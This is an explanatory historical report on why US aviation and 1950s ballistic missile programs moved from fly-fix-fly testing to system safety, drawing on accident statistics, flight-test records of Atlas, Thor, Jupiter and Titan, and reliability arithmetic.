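# Why US missile programs abandoned fly-fix-fly, and whether the same reasons apply to frontier AI

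## What fly-fix-fly means and when it can work

Fly-fix-fly is a way of developing an aircraft or missile, or of making an existing one safer. Engineers build the vehicle using the best knowledge they have, fly it until something goes wrong, fix the cause and fly it again. The practice grew up with early aviation. American missile programs adopted it in the 1950s and lost many vehicles that way. In the 1960s the Air Force began requiring its contractors to look for dangers by analysis before the first flight. Engineers named this practice system safety, and the Defense Department later set it down in a standard, MIL-STD-882. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, also correct many faults only after seeing them. Whether the missile engineers' reasons for changing course apply to AI developers is an open question.

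Most of the missiles concerned were intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that carry a nuclear warhead to a target more than about 5,500 kilometers away. The engines burn only for the first few minutes, then the warhead coasts through space and falls back through the atmosphere. The main subsystems are the engines and propellant tanks, the guidance equipment that calculates the course and when to cut off the engines, the flight controls that steer, and the reentry vehicle that shields the warhead from heat. The equipment on the ground matters just as much. A contribution to the *6th Joint Military-Industry Guided Missile Reliability Symposium* (1960) lists propellant loading systems, erectors, shelter doors, operating consoles and cabling among the things that affect whether a missile works. Even a single missile combined the work of several firms. Convair built Atlas, the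 first American ICBM, with engines from Rocketdyne. The Martin Company built Titan with engines from Aerojet, and Boeing assembled Minuteman.

### One turn of the loop

In a hypothetical test flight, a missile carries sensors that radio their readings to the ground. Ninety seconds after liftoff, an engine stops. Investigators compare the sensor readings with film, tracking data and any wreckage they can recover, and work backward from the shutdown. They find that fuel pressure fell just before it, and that vibration near one fuel line rose before that. They suspect that the line cracked, so they shake an identical line on a ground stand, and it cracks. The designers add a brace, and the factory changes the missiles already on the assembly line.

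The next flight tests the brace. If the brace holds, the missile flies past the ninety-second mark for the first time, where it may fail in ways that earlier flights ended too soon to show. This is one reason a single round of flying and fixing is seldom enough. A wrong diagnosis is worse than no progress, because it adds a new part to the missile without removing the original fault.

Engineers have used this loop both to develop new vehicles and to prevent repeat accidents in fleets already in service. *The History of System Safety*, the opening chapter of the textbook *System Safety for the 21st Century*, describes how engineers developing an aircraft would design it, fly it until it had a problem or crashed, correct the problem, and fly again. It says the method worked best with "low, slow aircraft". During development, engineers choose the conditions of each flight, and a failure harms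 a prototype and perhaps a test pilot who knew the risk.

Accident prevention in a fleet starts with an unplanned crash. In *Safety III*, a history and defense of safety engineering, MIT aeronautics professor Nancy Leveson (2020) describes how investigators reconstruct the causes, the operator acts to prevent a recurrence, and the lesson eventually passes into standards, codes of practice and regulations. The Aeronautical Systems Center (2010), an Air Force engineering organization, discusses seven serious threats to aircraft structural safety that past accident and incident investigations revealed. But the people harmed in such accidents are ordinary crews and passengers, and every other aircraft of the same type keeps flying with the fault until the fix reaches it.

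Leveson grants that fly-fix-fly reduced repeat accidents with identical causes. That benefit does not extend to accidents with different causes. *Safety I and Safety II*, an article in the military aviation magazine *The Mobility Forum*, traces the approach to a time when aircraft were simple. It points out that the approach assumes that a mishap is a chain of events, that each link either works or fails, and that investigators need only find the broken link.

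### Hazard, reliability and system safety

Some accidents have no broken link. To describe them, engineers separate several words that everyday speech runs together.

In engineering, a failure is the inability of a part or system to do what its specification requires. Reliability is the probability that a part or system meets its specification for a given time under given conditions. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions, whether or not any part has failed. Leveson illustrates hazards with a chemical plant. A release of toxic gas harms people only if the wind carries it to where they are. The plant's designer can't control the wind or where people are but can control the release, so the release is the hazard, and preventing it is the engineering task.

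Engineers can measure a part's reliability on a bench, but not its safety. Leveson uses the example of a valve in *An Introduction to System Safety*, an article for NASA's *ASK Magazine*. Engineers can establish how reliable the valve is, but a claim about the "safety of the valve" means nothing until they know what surrounds it. Suppose a relief valve opens at exactly the specified pressure every time, but vents fuel vapor into a closed compartment full of electrical switches. The valve is perfectly reliable, yet a single spark could cause an explosion, and a more reliable valve would not prevent that.

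Safety and reliability sometimes conflict. Leveson notes that a tank with thicker walls bursts less often, but if the thicker walls also raise the pressure at which it ruptures, the rupture can do more damage. Shutting a system down may be the right way to prevent a hazard, but it makes the system less reliable.

The valve and the compartment form an interface hazard, which arises from how subsystems, crews and procedures interact rather than from a single faulty part. Real cases often involve software. Leveson describes an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. When the crew tried to slow down with reverse thrust, the control software blocked the command because its conditions for recognizing a landing had not been met. The software included this block because reverse thrust is dangerous in flight. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway even though no component had failed,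 so an investigator looking only for a faulty part to replace would not have found one.

System safety is the engineering and management practice of identifying hazards from the concept stage on and eliminating or controlling them across the whole system. The cover of the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) gives the aim as "designing the safest possible systems consistent with mission requirements and cost effectiveness", which leaves room for trade-offs. Leveson estimates that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety while settling the concept, requirements and overall architecture. Most of those decisions are expensive to undo by the first flight, which is why the work starts early.

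### Experiment before the science exists

Even Leveson, one of the best-known advocates of system safety, accepts that engineers sometimes need to learn by experiment. She writes that fly-fix-fly was common very early in aviation, before aerodynamics existed as a science, and that when little is known scientifically about a new technology, "the only way to learn is through experimentation." But she adds that engineers do this work with test pilots and experimental rigs such as wind tunnels, and do not put the public's lives at risk.

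Another argument for testing still applies once the science matures. Leveson quotes Michael Griffin, a former head of NASA, who observed that engineers always apply their analysis to a theoretical model of a device in a theoretical model of the world. Where model and reality differ, the real device can fail in ways that no analyst considered. A flight test can expose such a difference even if nobody knew to look for it. This is the best case for fly-fix-fly, and system safety has no full answer to it, because analysts can only examine the hazards they think of.

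The history of steam power shows what happens without Leveson's proviso. Her essay *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (reprinted in the IEEE Product Safety Engineering Society's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021) recounts how high-pressure engines went into steamboats before anyone understood their boilers. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people. Engineers added safety valves, and lead plugs meant to melt when a boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing because the engineers did not understand the process they were repairing. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia then spent six years on experiments that exposed errors in the popular theories of why boilers burst, and in 1852 Congress passed a law that reduced steamboat accidents. Leveson calls trial and error a time-tested but very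 slow way to accumulate engineering knowledge.

### Six conditions for learning from failure

Fly-fix-fly worked tolerably well for early aircraft designers but badly for steamboat passengers. Six conditions explain most of the difference. The list is this report's own analysis, though several of the examples come from the literature.

1. Losses are affordable. The program can pay for each vehicle it destroys, and no loss is so large that even one would be too many; *The History of System Safety* gives nuclear weapons and space travel as cases that had to be safe the first time.
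2. Tests resemble use. At the 1960 missile reliability symposium a contributor warned that a system developed in Florida and demonstrated in California does not necessarily give the Strategic Air Command, which operated the missiles, a true measure for one based in Wyoming.
3. Failures are visible. An Atlas-Centaur rocket that lost thrust just above its pad in 1965, fell back and exploded left no doubt that something was wrong, whereas a guidance error that matters only on a wartime trajectory may leave no trace in a test.
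4. Causes can be found. Investigators need enough data, and enough understanding of the process, to tell the cause of a failure from its side effects, as the boiler engineers could not.
5. Fixes carry over to the next design. Leveson cites the inertial reference system of the European Ariane 4 rocket, which worked safely there and contributed to the loss of the first Ariane 5, because the new rocket flew a different trajectory.
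6. There is time to fix before the next exposure. Before the Second World War, in Leveson's account, the chemical industry grew slowly enough to learn from experience; afterward the size and complexity of its plants outran that kind of learning.

Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. Steamboat explosions were highly visible, but for decades this did little good because no one could say what caused them.

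### What a short test series can reveal

Even a program that meets all six conditions can learn only from failures that occur, and a short series of tests may not reveal a rare fault. Suppose a flaw makes a missile fail in 1 flight out of 100, and each flight is independent. The chance that 20 flights in a row avoid this failure is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent, so engineers would have only about an 18 percent chance of seeing it. They would need 69 flights for an even chance and 299 for a 95 percent chance.

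The same formula gives the chance of seeing other faults at least once:

| Fault appears in | 20 flights | 100 flights | 300 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flight in 10 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 flight in 100 | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 flight in 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 26% |

Fly-fix-fly is thus very good at removing common faults, which are plentiful in a new design. It gets slower as the remaining faults get rarer. If a missile had ten separate flaws, each causing 1 flight in 100 to fail, twenty flights would reveal fewer than two of them on average. Repairing those would lower the chance of failure per flight from about 10 percent to about 8 percent.

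Clean test records need the same caution. A missile that fails on average once in seven flights still has a nearly 5 percent chance of completing twenty without a failure. Airliners and reactors need far higher reliability, and *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2016) reports doubts among scholars of science and technology about whether anyone can calculate it in advance. Leveson warns that people who work with a system every day may also assume a practice is safe because nothing went wrong the first hundred times. If a flaw strikes on average once in a hundred tries, there is a 37 percent chance that it won't appear in the first hundred.

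An operational fleet makes enough flights to reveal rare faults. If it makes 10,000 flights in a year, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 flights will appear about ten times that year unless someone corrects it, each time with a crew aboard.

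## Aircraft losses after 1945 and the first calls to design safety in

The US Air Force flew far more than that in the 1950s, and its aircraft crashed often. Leveson, citing the safety engineer Willie Hammer, reports that the service lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, killing 8,547 people, 3,822 of them pilots. It lost an average of about 514 aircraft and 570 people a year.

The *United States Air Force Statistical Digest Fiscal Year 1959* lists 116 aircraft destroyed and 146 people killed in accidents during the last three months of 1958. At that rate, a full year's losses would be 464 aircraft and 584 deaths. One quarter from the middle of the period can't confirm a fifteen-year total, but it makes Hammer's figures plausible.

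The accident rate per flying hour was falling quickly. The Air Force had 44.22 major accidents per 100,000 flying hours in 1947, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Plague of Accidents* (2004), and the rate first fell below 10 in 1959. A chart in the magazine shows the rate for all the US services falling for nearly four decades up to 1996, except for a brief rise in the mid-1960s.

The Air Force cut its accident rate by more than three-quarters before it required system safety of any missile contractor. Critics of fly-fix-fly have to account for this decline. Training, equipment and missions changed over the same years, so repairs weren't the only cause, but safety could clearly improve quickly under the method.

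The average also hid large differences between aircraft. These are the figures for October to December 1958:

| Aircraft | Flying hours | Major accidents | Accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 2,011,255 | 187 | 9 |
| Cargo aircraft | about 712,000 | 22 | 3 |
| Jet fighters | 354,006 | 84 | 24 |
| F-100 fighter | 108,521 | 26 | 24 |
| F-104 fighter | 5,288 | 3 | 57 |

The F-104 was then new, and three accidents were too few to establish its accident rate. But it had five more in the next three months, in only 6,242 flight hours.

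### How investigators arrived at pilot error

In 1950 the Air Force set up a Directorate of Flight Safety Research at Norton Air Force Base in California. Its successor office supplied the accident tables in the 1959 digest. The tables show that the Air Force sorted causes into pilot error, supervisory personnel, maintenance personnel, materiel failure, airbases and airways, and everything else, including weather and undetermined causes. An accident could have several causes but only one primary cause.

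Pilot error was the most common primary cause of major accidents. It accounted for 106 of the 241 from July to September 1958 (44 percent) and 69 of the 194 from April to June 1959 (36 percent), when materiel failure was close behind with 62. Pilot error was a primary or contributing cause of 164 of the 241 accidents and 115 of the 194. Leveson writes that pilots got the blame for most Air Force accidents, which is true of these two quarters only if contributing causes are counted.

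The rule of one primary cause per accident most understated the role of people far from the cockpit. From April to June 1959, supervisors counted as the primary cause of 4 accidents but played some part in 47. The first number alone gave little reason to examine how commanders planned flights or assigned crews.

The tables also had no column for design. Suppose a cockpit has identical handles for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side, and a tired pilot pulls the wrong one just after touching down. An investigator could accurately record pilot error, and the Air Force could retrain the pilot or warn the squadron, but the handles would still be identical and another tired pilot could make the same mistake. The Air Force Safety Agency acknowledges a similar problem in its account of accidents in the late 1980s. It attributes about two-thirds of them to operations, but adds that some of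 these also involved poor design for human users and that the number of design failures is hard to determine.

Pilots did make mistakes. By Air & Space Forces Magazine's count, the Air Force still lost 127 aircraft to human error between 1993 and 2002, long after system safety had become routine, compared with 85 lost to engine and other system failures. The dispute was over whether investigators should stop once they had found the pilot's mistake.

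### Why repairs prevented only repeats

A civil accident shows how narrow a repair could be. In July 1946 a Lockheed Constellation airliner crashed near Reading, Pennsylvania, killing five crew members and seriously injuring a sixth. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then investigated US civil accidents, traced the crash to a metal stud that carried an electrical lead through the fuselage skin. The stud failed, arcing set fire to the insulation, and the smoke grew too thick for the crew to keep control.

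Jerome Lederer, an aeronautical engineer who had earlier run the Board's Safety Bureau, later recalled that hydraulic fluid had soaked the glass-wool lining of a baggage compartment before the spark reached it (reprinted in Flight Safety Foundation's *Jerry Lederer*, 2002). The fire therefore needed a leak, an absorbent lining and an electrical fault close together. A stronger stud would have prevented an identical accident, but not a fire started by a different spark near another soaked lining.

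New aircraft made the problem worse because they brought faults that no earlier crash had exposed. The Air Force was replacing its fleet very fast. According to the *United States Air Force Statistical Digest Fiscal Year 1953*, between the end of 1952 and June 1953 the number of F-51 propeller fighters fell from 742 to 435, while the number of F-86 jet fighters rose from 1,089 to 2,041. Much of what mechanics had learned from crashes about the F-51's piston engine was of little use for maintaining a jet.

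The same thing happens with much later aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine described the C-17 transport in 2004 as highly reliable but liable to break "in unexpected ways". It also reported that changes to training and procedures can take two years or more to put into effect. Crews keep flying with a known danger during that time.

### The engineers' case

Some aeronautical engineers thought manufacturers should look for such dangers while the aircraft was still being designed. In January 1946, Amos L. Wood gave a paper to the Institute of the Aeronautical Sciences in New York on how an aircraft manufacturer should organize its safety program. The Air Force Safety Agency regards it as the first formal presentation of system safety, although the term did not yet exist.

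Wood wanted manufacturers to consider safety throughout design and to analyze accidents before they happened as well as after. He also called for designs that would make human errors less likely, a remedy people tend to overlook when they attribute a crash to pilot error. He still wanted to learn from crashes, and his program included safety education and statistical work on past accidents.

William I. Stieglitz took up Wood's paper that September in "Engineering for Safety", a talk at another meeting of the institute. The institute's *Aeronautical Engineering Review* printed the talk in February 1948. Stieglitz argued that engineers must design safety into an airplane just as they design in performance and structural strength. Manufacturers did not expect every engineer to be an expert aerodynamicist, so they employed specialist groups for aerodynamics, stress and weight. He wanted them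 to add a safety group with the same standing.

His call for a separate safety group was more original than his call to design safety in, which Leveson points out engineers have tried to do for at least a century. A designer who already has to meet targets for speed, weight and cost may give safety whatever attention is left over. A separate group has time to study hazards and, if management backs it, the standing to object.

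Stieglitz also saw that such a group would struggle to justify its budget, because when no accident happens, nobody can prove that a particular design feature prevented one.

Later advocates ran into this difficulty too. The Air Force Safety Agency compares two Navy fighters with similar missions, the F-4, which had no formal system safety program, and the F-14, whose airframe had one. Up to 1981 the F-4 had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 hours and the F-14 had 5.77. The agency concedes that this doesn't prove the program's merit, because the F-14 was a more modern aircraft from a different contractor and flew in different conditions. The agency is right to be cautious, since a fair test would need two aircraft that differed only in the safety program, and nobody builds aircraft to run that test.

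The Constellation crash led to the creation of an institution for the safety movement. Lederer had begun his career as an engineer for the US Air Mail Service in the 1920s, where so many aircraft crashed that salvaged wings piled up with no fuselages to fit them. In his first safety bulletin, he asked pilots who had to crash to aim between two trees, so that the wings would come off and the fuselage would survive. He later wrote safety newsletters for an aviation insurer. After the Constellation hearings, several specialists who knew the newsletters suggested that the whole industry needed something similar.

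Lederer then organized a meeting at the institute where Wood had spoken and Stieglitz later would. The meeting led to an organization called Aircraft Engineering for Safety, which became the Flight Safety Foundation in 1947. Lederer directed it until 1967, running seminars, courses for accident investigators and exchanges of information between competing companies. According to Leveson, the seminars brought engineers together with managers and the people who operated aircraft.

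C. O. Miller gave a paper at one of these seminars in 1954, and Leveson writes that the term "system safety" "may have first been used" in it. Her caution is reasonable because much of the surviving story comes from Miller himself. For example, the Air Force Safety Agency takes its account of Wood and Stieglitz from a work he wrote in 1966.

The Air Force began its own conferences with industry in 1954. They dealt with one subsystem at a time, such as propulsion, electrical equipment or flight controls, and Leveson notes that they did not at first address safety as a problem of the whole system. The Constellation fire suggests that this approach could miss hazards involving more than one subsystem. Wiring and hydraulics specialists, meeting separately, might not consider what happens when fluid from a leaking pipe collects next to a live connection.

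### A name from later accounts

The origin of the phrase "fly-fix-fly" is unclear. The Air Force Safety Agency (2000), Braman (2018) in *History of System Safety*, and Leveson all apply it to the older practice decades later, as a familiar label, without saying who first used it or when. All three write as supporters of system safety. The passages from Wood and Stieglitz that the Agency quotes do not contain the phrase. These accounts are therefore not evidence that engineers of the 1940s and 1950s described their own work this way.

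The label also makes the practice sound cruder than it was. In Braman's description, engineers first tried to eliminate hazards in the original design, then corrected problems that appeared in testing or use. They did not search systematically for hazards they had missed.

### Why aviation could keep flying and fixing

This approach was tolerable in aviation for a long time because most flights ended safely and investigators could learn from most accidents. In the last quarter of 1958, the Air Force had about one major accident per 10,800 flight hours. Only 47 of the 187 accidents killed anyone, so in the other 140 investigators could normally ask the crew what they had seen, heard and felt. In 71 cases, the damaged aircraft survived and could be inspected.

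Investigators could also test their theories on other aircraft of the same type. In August 1940 a Douglas DC-3 airliner crashed in a thunderstorm near Lovettsville, Virginia, killing 25 people. A report had reached the Senate that the DC-3 behaved dangerously in a stall, when a wing loses lift. The Civil Aeronautics Board then came under pressure to ground the DC-3, which carried about 90 percent of US air passengers and cargo. Lederer, who was in charge of the Board's Safety Bureau, borrowed two DC-3s from airlines and sent them to Langley Field in Virginia to have their aerodynamics evaluated again. The Board rejected the stall theory and concluded that lightning had disabled the pilots.

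Fly-fix-fly also worked best on aircraft that were already numerous and helped least with new ones, because rare faults took longer to appear in a small fleet. At the pace of late 1958, a fault that struck an F-100 once in 100,000 flying hours would have appeared about once a quarter. The same fault in the F-104, which flew only 5,288 hours that quarter, would have taken nearly five years on average to appear.

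The Air Force could also replace the aircraft it lost. It owned 21,363 in June 1953, so losing 514 in a year would have reduced its fleet by about 2.4 percent. The service could sustain losses at that rate, though several hundred people died each year.

Accidents cost more as aircraft grew more expensive. The Air Force Safety Agency puts annual losses at around $100 million in the mid-1950s and close to $1 billion in the late 1980s, although by then the accident rate was below 2 per 100,000 hours. It counts about 50 aircraft lost in 1989, equivalent to a fighter wing. That is very roughly $20 million per aircraft, compared with $200,000 in the 1950s, and inflation explains only part of the difference.

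Missile engineers had few of these advantages even at the start. A ballistic missile did not come back even from a successful test, and it carried no crew to describe what had gone wrong. Leveson notes that this also meant failures could not be blamed on pilots.

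## Flight-test failures of Atlas, Thor, Jupiter and Titan, 1957 to 1961

Four American ballistic missiles made their first flights from Cape Canaveral, Florida, between January 1957 and February 1959. The Air Force developed Thor and the Army developed Jupiter, both intermediate-range missiles meant for targets about 1,500 miles away. The Air Force also developed Atlas and Titan I, its first two ICBMs. All four programs lost missiles in their first year of flying, and engineers had to work out why, sometimes with the next missile nearly ready to launch.

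### Why the Air Force built everything at once

The Soviet threat led the Air Force to hurry its missile programs. According to Neufeld (1990), a history published by the Office of Air Force History, the Korean War, reports of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles and the Soviet test of a hydrogen device in August 1953 changed official thinking and convinced Trevor Gardner, the Air Force's special assistant for research and development, that the threat mattered more than saving money. In May 1954 the Air Force gave Atlas its highest development priority. It put General Bernard Schriever in charge of a new missile office in California, the Western Development Division, and later ordered Titan in case Atlas failed.

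Before the Second World War, aircraft builders worked in sequence. A manufacturer delivered a prototype, and military engineers added electronics and weapons, tested it and had it redesigned before the service ordered aircraft in large numbers (Johnson, *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation*, 2002). Schriever thought this was too slow. He used an approach called concurrency, which means designing, testing, producing and deploying a weapon at the same time to field it sooner. His contractors designed the missile, the factory tooling, the launch bases and the crew training all at once.

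Concurrency made each design fault more expensive. In sequential development, a fault discovered in a prototype affected little else, but under concurrency it could also affect missiles the factory had already built, production tooling, ground equipment and training courses. Johnson writes of "tremendous cost overruns" as contractors threw out tooling, rebuilt missile bases and retrained crews, but he gives no total for these retrofits.

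More frequent flights also left less time to find the cause of a failure. The first two Atlas flights were 106 days apart, but in the last months of 1959 the Air Force was testing an Atlas about every two weeks. On February 7, 1958, a short circuit in a sensor on the small steering engines sent an Atlas tumbling out of control. The same fault destroyed another on February 20. In the thirteen days between those flights, engineers had either not found the cause or not managed to correct the second missile.

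The Air Force also deployed Atlas before it had a good test record. According to Mark Cleary's *The 6555th*, an official history of the Air Force launch wing at Cape Canaveral, the Air Force accepted Atlas as a weapon on September 1, 1959. By then it had flown five missiles of the operational model, Atlas D, from the Cape, and the first three had exploded within three minutes of launch. About a week later, the head of the Strategic Air Command declared the missile operational. Work was already under way on bases in Wyoming and Nebraska.

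Schriever's supporters could answer that the country had an ICBM on alert only five years after Atlas became a priority. In his foreword to Johnson's book, Richard Hallion, then the Air Force Historian, credits concurrency with producing a family of missiles and space vehicles. But he also writes that in cutting red tape it removed some necessary checks and balances, which led to flight failures and overruns.

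### What counted as a success

The launch wing rated each flight by how much information it produced about a few primary objectives. Cleary notes that an apparent failure could therefore be "a very successful test". If the aim was to measure how the airframe behaved in the first minute, the test might have fully met its objective even if the missile exploded in the second.

The table uses Cleary's ratings unless the last column names another source. It leaves out space launches, and it does not cover every flight of each missile, because he does not rate them all.

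| Missile and model | Dates | Flights | Met objectives | Partly met | Failed | Success rate | With partial successes | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor, first year | Jan–Dec 1957 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 56% | 78% | Cleary |
| Thor, later tests | Nov 1958–Dec 1959 | 28 | 22 | 6 partly met or failed | – | 79% | unknown | Cleary |
| Jupiter | Mar 1957–Feb 1960 | 29 | 22 | 5 | 2 | 76% | 93% | US Army |
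| Atlas A | Jun 1957–Jun 1958 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 38% | 38% | Johnson |
| Atlas B | Jul 1958–Feb 1959 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 67% | Cleary |
| Atlas C | Dec 1958–Aug 1959 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 67% | 67% | Cleary |
| Atlas D, first year | Apr–Dec 1959 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 54% | 77% | Cleary |
| Atlas E, first four | Oct 1960–Feb 1961 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 25% | 25% | Cleary |
| Titan I | Feb 1959–Oct 1960 | 24 | 15 | 2 | 7 | 63% | 71% | Cleary |

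The number of failures in Thor's first year depends on the definition of failure. Cleary calls the flight of August 30, 1957, successful, although the missile broke in half after 93 seconds and fell into the Atlantic about 20 miles from the launch site. He also counts the flight of October 11 as a success, but the launch database Outrocket lists it as a failure in its entry *Missile test* because a turbopump, which forces propellant into the engine, broke down after 152 seconds.

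Counting only missiles that flew as planned therefore gives Thor three successes in nine flights, or 33 percent. Cleary's ratings give 56 percent, or 78 percent with partial successes included. These figures exclude a tenth Thor, which exploded on its stand in May 1957 when its fuel tank ruptured five minutes before the planned launch.

The Army also rated Jupiter's flights generously. Four of the seven flights in 1957 had serious problems, but the Army recorded only two failures in the whole program, so it must have rated at least two of the four as partial successes. Astronautix's *Jupiter* lists one flight as partially successful even though the missile broke up after 93 seconds.

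Summary figures can hide these choices. By early 1959, according to The Space Review, the Air Force had launched 29 Thors from the Cape with 22 "partial or complete successes". That is 76 percent, but the figure combines partial and complete successes, so it doesn't show how many missiles would have reached a target.

Both ways of counting are useful. A designer wants to know whether the flight provided the information it was meant to provide, but a commander who may have to fire the missile in a war cares only whether the warhead reaches its target. By the commander's standard, most of the partial successes were failures.

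### From failure to repair

The Army's second Jupiter, launched in late April 1957, is a good example of the fly-fix-fly loop working quickly. The missile flew normally for about 70 seconds, then swung up and down and from side to side, more and more widely, until it broke apart at 93 seconds. Engineers used readings from its many instruments to trace the failure to the propellant, which had begun to slosh in the tanks as the missile tilted onto its course. The sloshing grew until the missile became unstable.

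Engineers put the center section of a Jupiter on a railroad flatcar and shook it to imitate the forces of flight. They tried several kinds of baffles, which are barriers inside a tank that break up the liquid's movement. A cone-shaped baffle worked best in the fuel tank and an accordion-shaped one in the liquid oxygen tank. The next Jupiter flew at the end of May and landed 253 nautical miles short of its predicted impact point, but the sloshing did not destroy it. This was the first successful flight of an American intermediate-range missile.

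This repair went well because the missile had recorded the failure as it developed and engineers could reproduce it on the ground. They could then compare several remedies without using up a missile to test each one.

The first two Atlas losses were harder to explain. On June 11, 1957, the engines lost thrust about 24 seconds after liftoff, and the missile looped through its own trail of fire before a safety officer destroyed it. On September 25, the second missile's engines ran normally for about 32 seconds before losing power. Cleary blames the second loss on a regulator in the liquid oxygen supply, but engineers have also attributed both losses to overheating and vibration around the engines.

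The third Atlas flew successfully on December 17. The Soviet Union had by then put two Sputniks into orbit, and Time's *The Flight of Big Annie* describes red-eyed crews at the Cape working day and night to get the missile ready. Their changes were good enough for that flight, but one success could not settle which explanation was right.

If overheating caused the two Atlas losses, the Army had met the same kind of fault three months earlier. Its first Jupiter broke up on March 1, 1957, after 74 seconds, and Outrocket traces the loss to overheating around the engine. The Army's solution might not have suited Atlas, though, because the Atlas and Jupiter had different tail sections.

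A flaw in the ground equipment destroyed the second Thor, on April 19, 1957. It had climbed several thousand feet and seemed to be flying well, according to a report in the New Zealand newspaper Press, *Missile Off Course* (1957). A range safety officer, whose job was to protect people from stray missiles, blew it up because his radar display wrongly showed it leaving its course. He had responded properly to the information he had, and no repair to the missile would have prevented a recurrence.

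Two Titan losses in 1959 also involved equipment meant to prevent accidents. On August 14, explosive bolts held a Titan down while its engines built up thrust. Cleary describes what happened when the bolts fired too soon:

1. The missile lifted off early, while cables still connected it to the ground equipment.
2. One of those connections sent the ground equipment a signal that the missile was not ready to fly.
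3. The ground equipment automatically shut down the engines.
4. The missile fell back through the launcher and exploded.

Shutting down the engines is the right response to a fault while the missile is on its stand, but after liftoff it is certain to destroy the missile. Engineers could correct the timing of the bolts, but the loss also depended on a shutdown command that could still reach the missile in the air.

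Titans also carried explosives so that a safety officer could destroy one that went off course. On December 12, the explosives in a Titan's first stage ruptured its fuel tank about four seconds after launch. The second stage fell back onto the pad and blew up. Cleary doesn't explain why the explosives went off. Engineers couldn't remove the explosives, because people living near the Cape needed protection from stray missiles.

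Some losses began with a mistake by the launch crew. The Space Review describes a Thor at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California that climbed straight up and never turned toward its target because someone had left a piece of safety wire in the device that controlled its planned turns. Safety officers destroyed the missile, but they had not allowed for high-altitude winds, which carried some of the debris to the edge of a nearby town. In response, designers could make the wire harder to overlook, or commanders could change the checklist.

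### What flying and fixing achieved

All four missiles did better in later flights.

| Missile | Earlier flights that succeeded | Later flights that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Thor | 5 of 9 in 1957 (56%) | 19 of 23 in 1959 (83%) |
| Jupiter | 3 of 7 in 1957 (43%) | 19 of 22 from 1958 on (86%) |
| Atlas | 3 of 8 Atlas A (38%) | 68% of Atlas D |
| Titan I | 6 of 11 in the first three production lots (55%) | 9 of 13 in the next two (69%) |

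Chance may account for part of these gains, because the numbers are small, but the later tests were often harder. Cleary gives the planned range of Atlas A as 460 nautical miles, with no need for guidance over a full intercontinental course, while Atlas D had to cover 5,500. Even a constant success rate across the two models would therefore have been progress.

Jupiter's good record was partly due to earlier work on the Army's Redstone missile. Many of Jupiter's components were improved versions of Redstone parts. The Army also flew 25 modified Redstones between 1955 and 1958 to test Jupiter equipment, and rated 20 of those flights successful. The Army had therefore found some of Jupiter's faults before the period covered by the table above.

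Some of these gains evidently did not carry over when a design changed. Titan's first four flights met nearly all their objectives, but they mainly tested the first stage. Only two of the seven flights from the next two production lots succeeded. By Cleary's account, the first three missiles of the next Atlas version, the Atlas E, broke up or lost power between October 1960 and January 1961, after more than three years of Atlas testing.

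Some faults did disappear. Sloshing was no longer one of Jupiter's major problems once the baffles were installed. Four Thors exploded on or just above their pads between January 1957 and April 1958, and Cleary reports no more such explosions at the Cape through 1959.

Turbopump problems lasted much longer. Besides the Thor lost in October 1957, a pump failure cut short a Jupiter flight that December, according to Outrocket, and another disabled an Atlas in September 1958. This Day in Aviation describes a Thor-based space rocket that exploded after 73.6 seconds because a bearing in the pump's gearbox had seized. North American Aviation supplied the engines for all three missiles, so a weakness in its pumps could threaten all three programs, and one good repair could help them all.

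The same valve fault destroyed two Atlas missiles less than four months apart in 1959. Atlas dropped its two booster engines during flight, and a valve was supposed to seal the fuel line when they separated. The valve stayed open on an Atlas C in February and on an Atlas D in June, and both missiles lost tank pressure and broke up.

The causes of failure had changed by the time the Atlas D flew. Of the 13 failures Johnson reports in that series, five came from random part failures, four from mistakes by personnel, two from engine problems and two from design flaws. Fly-fix-fly had worked well on design flaws, since a corrected drawing improves every missile built from it. It was much less effective against random part failures, because replacing a bad relay on one missile doesn't keep another relay from failing on the next.

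The rockets eventually became reliable. According to Johnson, Atlas, Titan and Thor-Delta all succeeded in more than 90 percent of their flights as space launchers from the mid-1960s on. But the Air Force had retired Atlas and Titan I as weapons by March 1965, so much of the improvement came too late for the missiles' original purpose. By then engineers were also doing much more than flying rockets and fixing what failed.

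### Testing more before each flight

They had begun some of that work before the first Atlas flew. Schriever did not trust Convair to make all of Atlas's subsystems work together, so he hired a new firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, to do systems engineering, which meant checking the other contractors' designs and making sure the missile's parts fitted together. The firm's engineers found that the Martin Company had planned an inefficient trajectory for Titan. Their correction added 600 miles to Titan's range, as much as cutting its weight by 10 percent would have.

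Johnson reports that Ramo-Wooldridge estimated an ICBM would need to succeed in 90 percent of flights under ideal test conditions to have a 50 percent chance of working in a war. No subsystem could then fail more than 2 or 3 percent of the time. For example, a missile with four subsystems that each worked 97.5 percent of the time would succeed in about 90 percent of flights (0.975^4).

The Air Force could not demonstrate subsystem failure rates as low as 2 or 3 percent in flight. To be 95 percent confident that a subsystem failed no more than 3 percent of the time, engineers would need 99 flights in which it never failed. A limit of 2 percent would take 149 such flights. Titan I made 47 flights from Cape Canaveral in its entire test program, according to Lethbridge's *Titan I Fact Sheet*.

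Ramo-Wooldridge therefore wanted contractors to test every component and subsystem thoroughly before assembling a missile. The first flights would use only the airframe, engines and autopilot, and engineers would add other subsystems once those worked. They could also fire the engines with the missile tied down, which let them observe the propulsion system at length without losing the vehicle.

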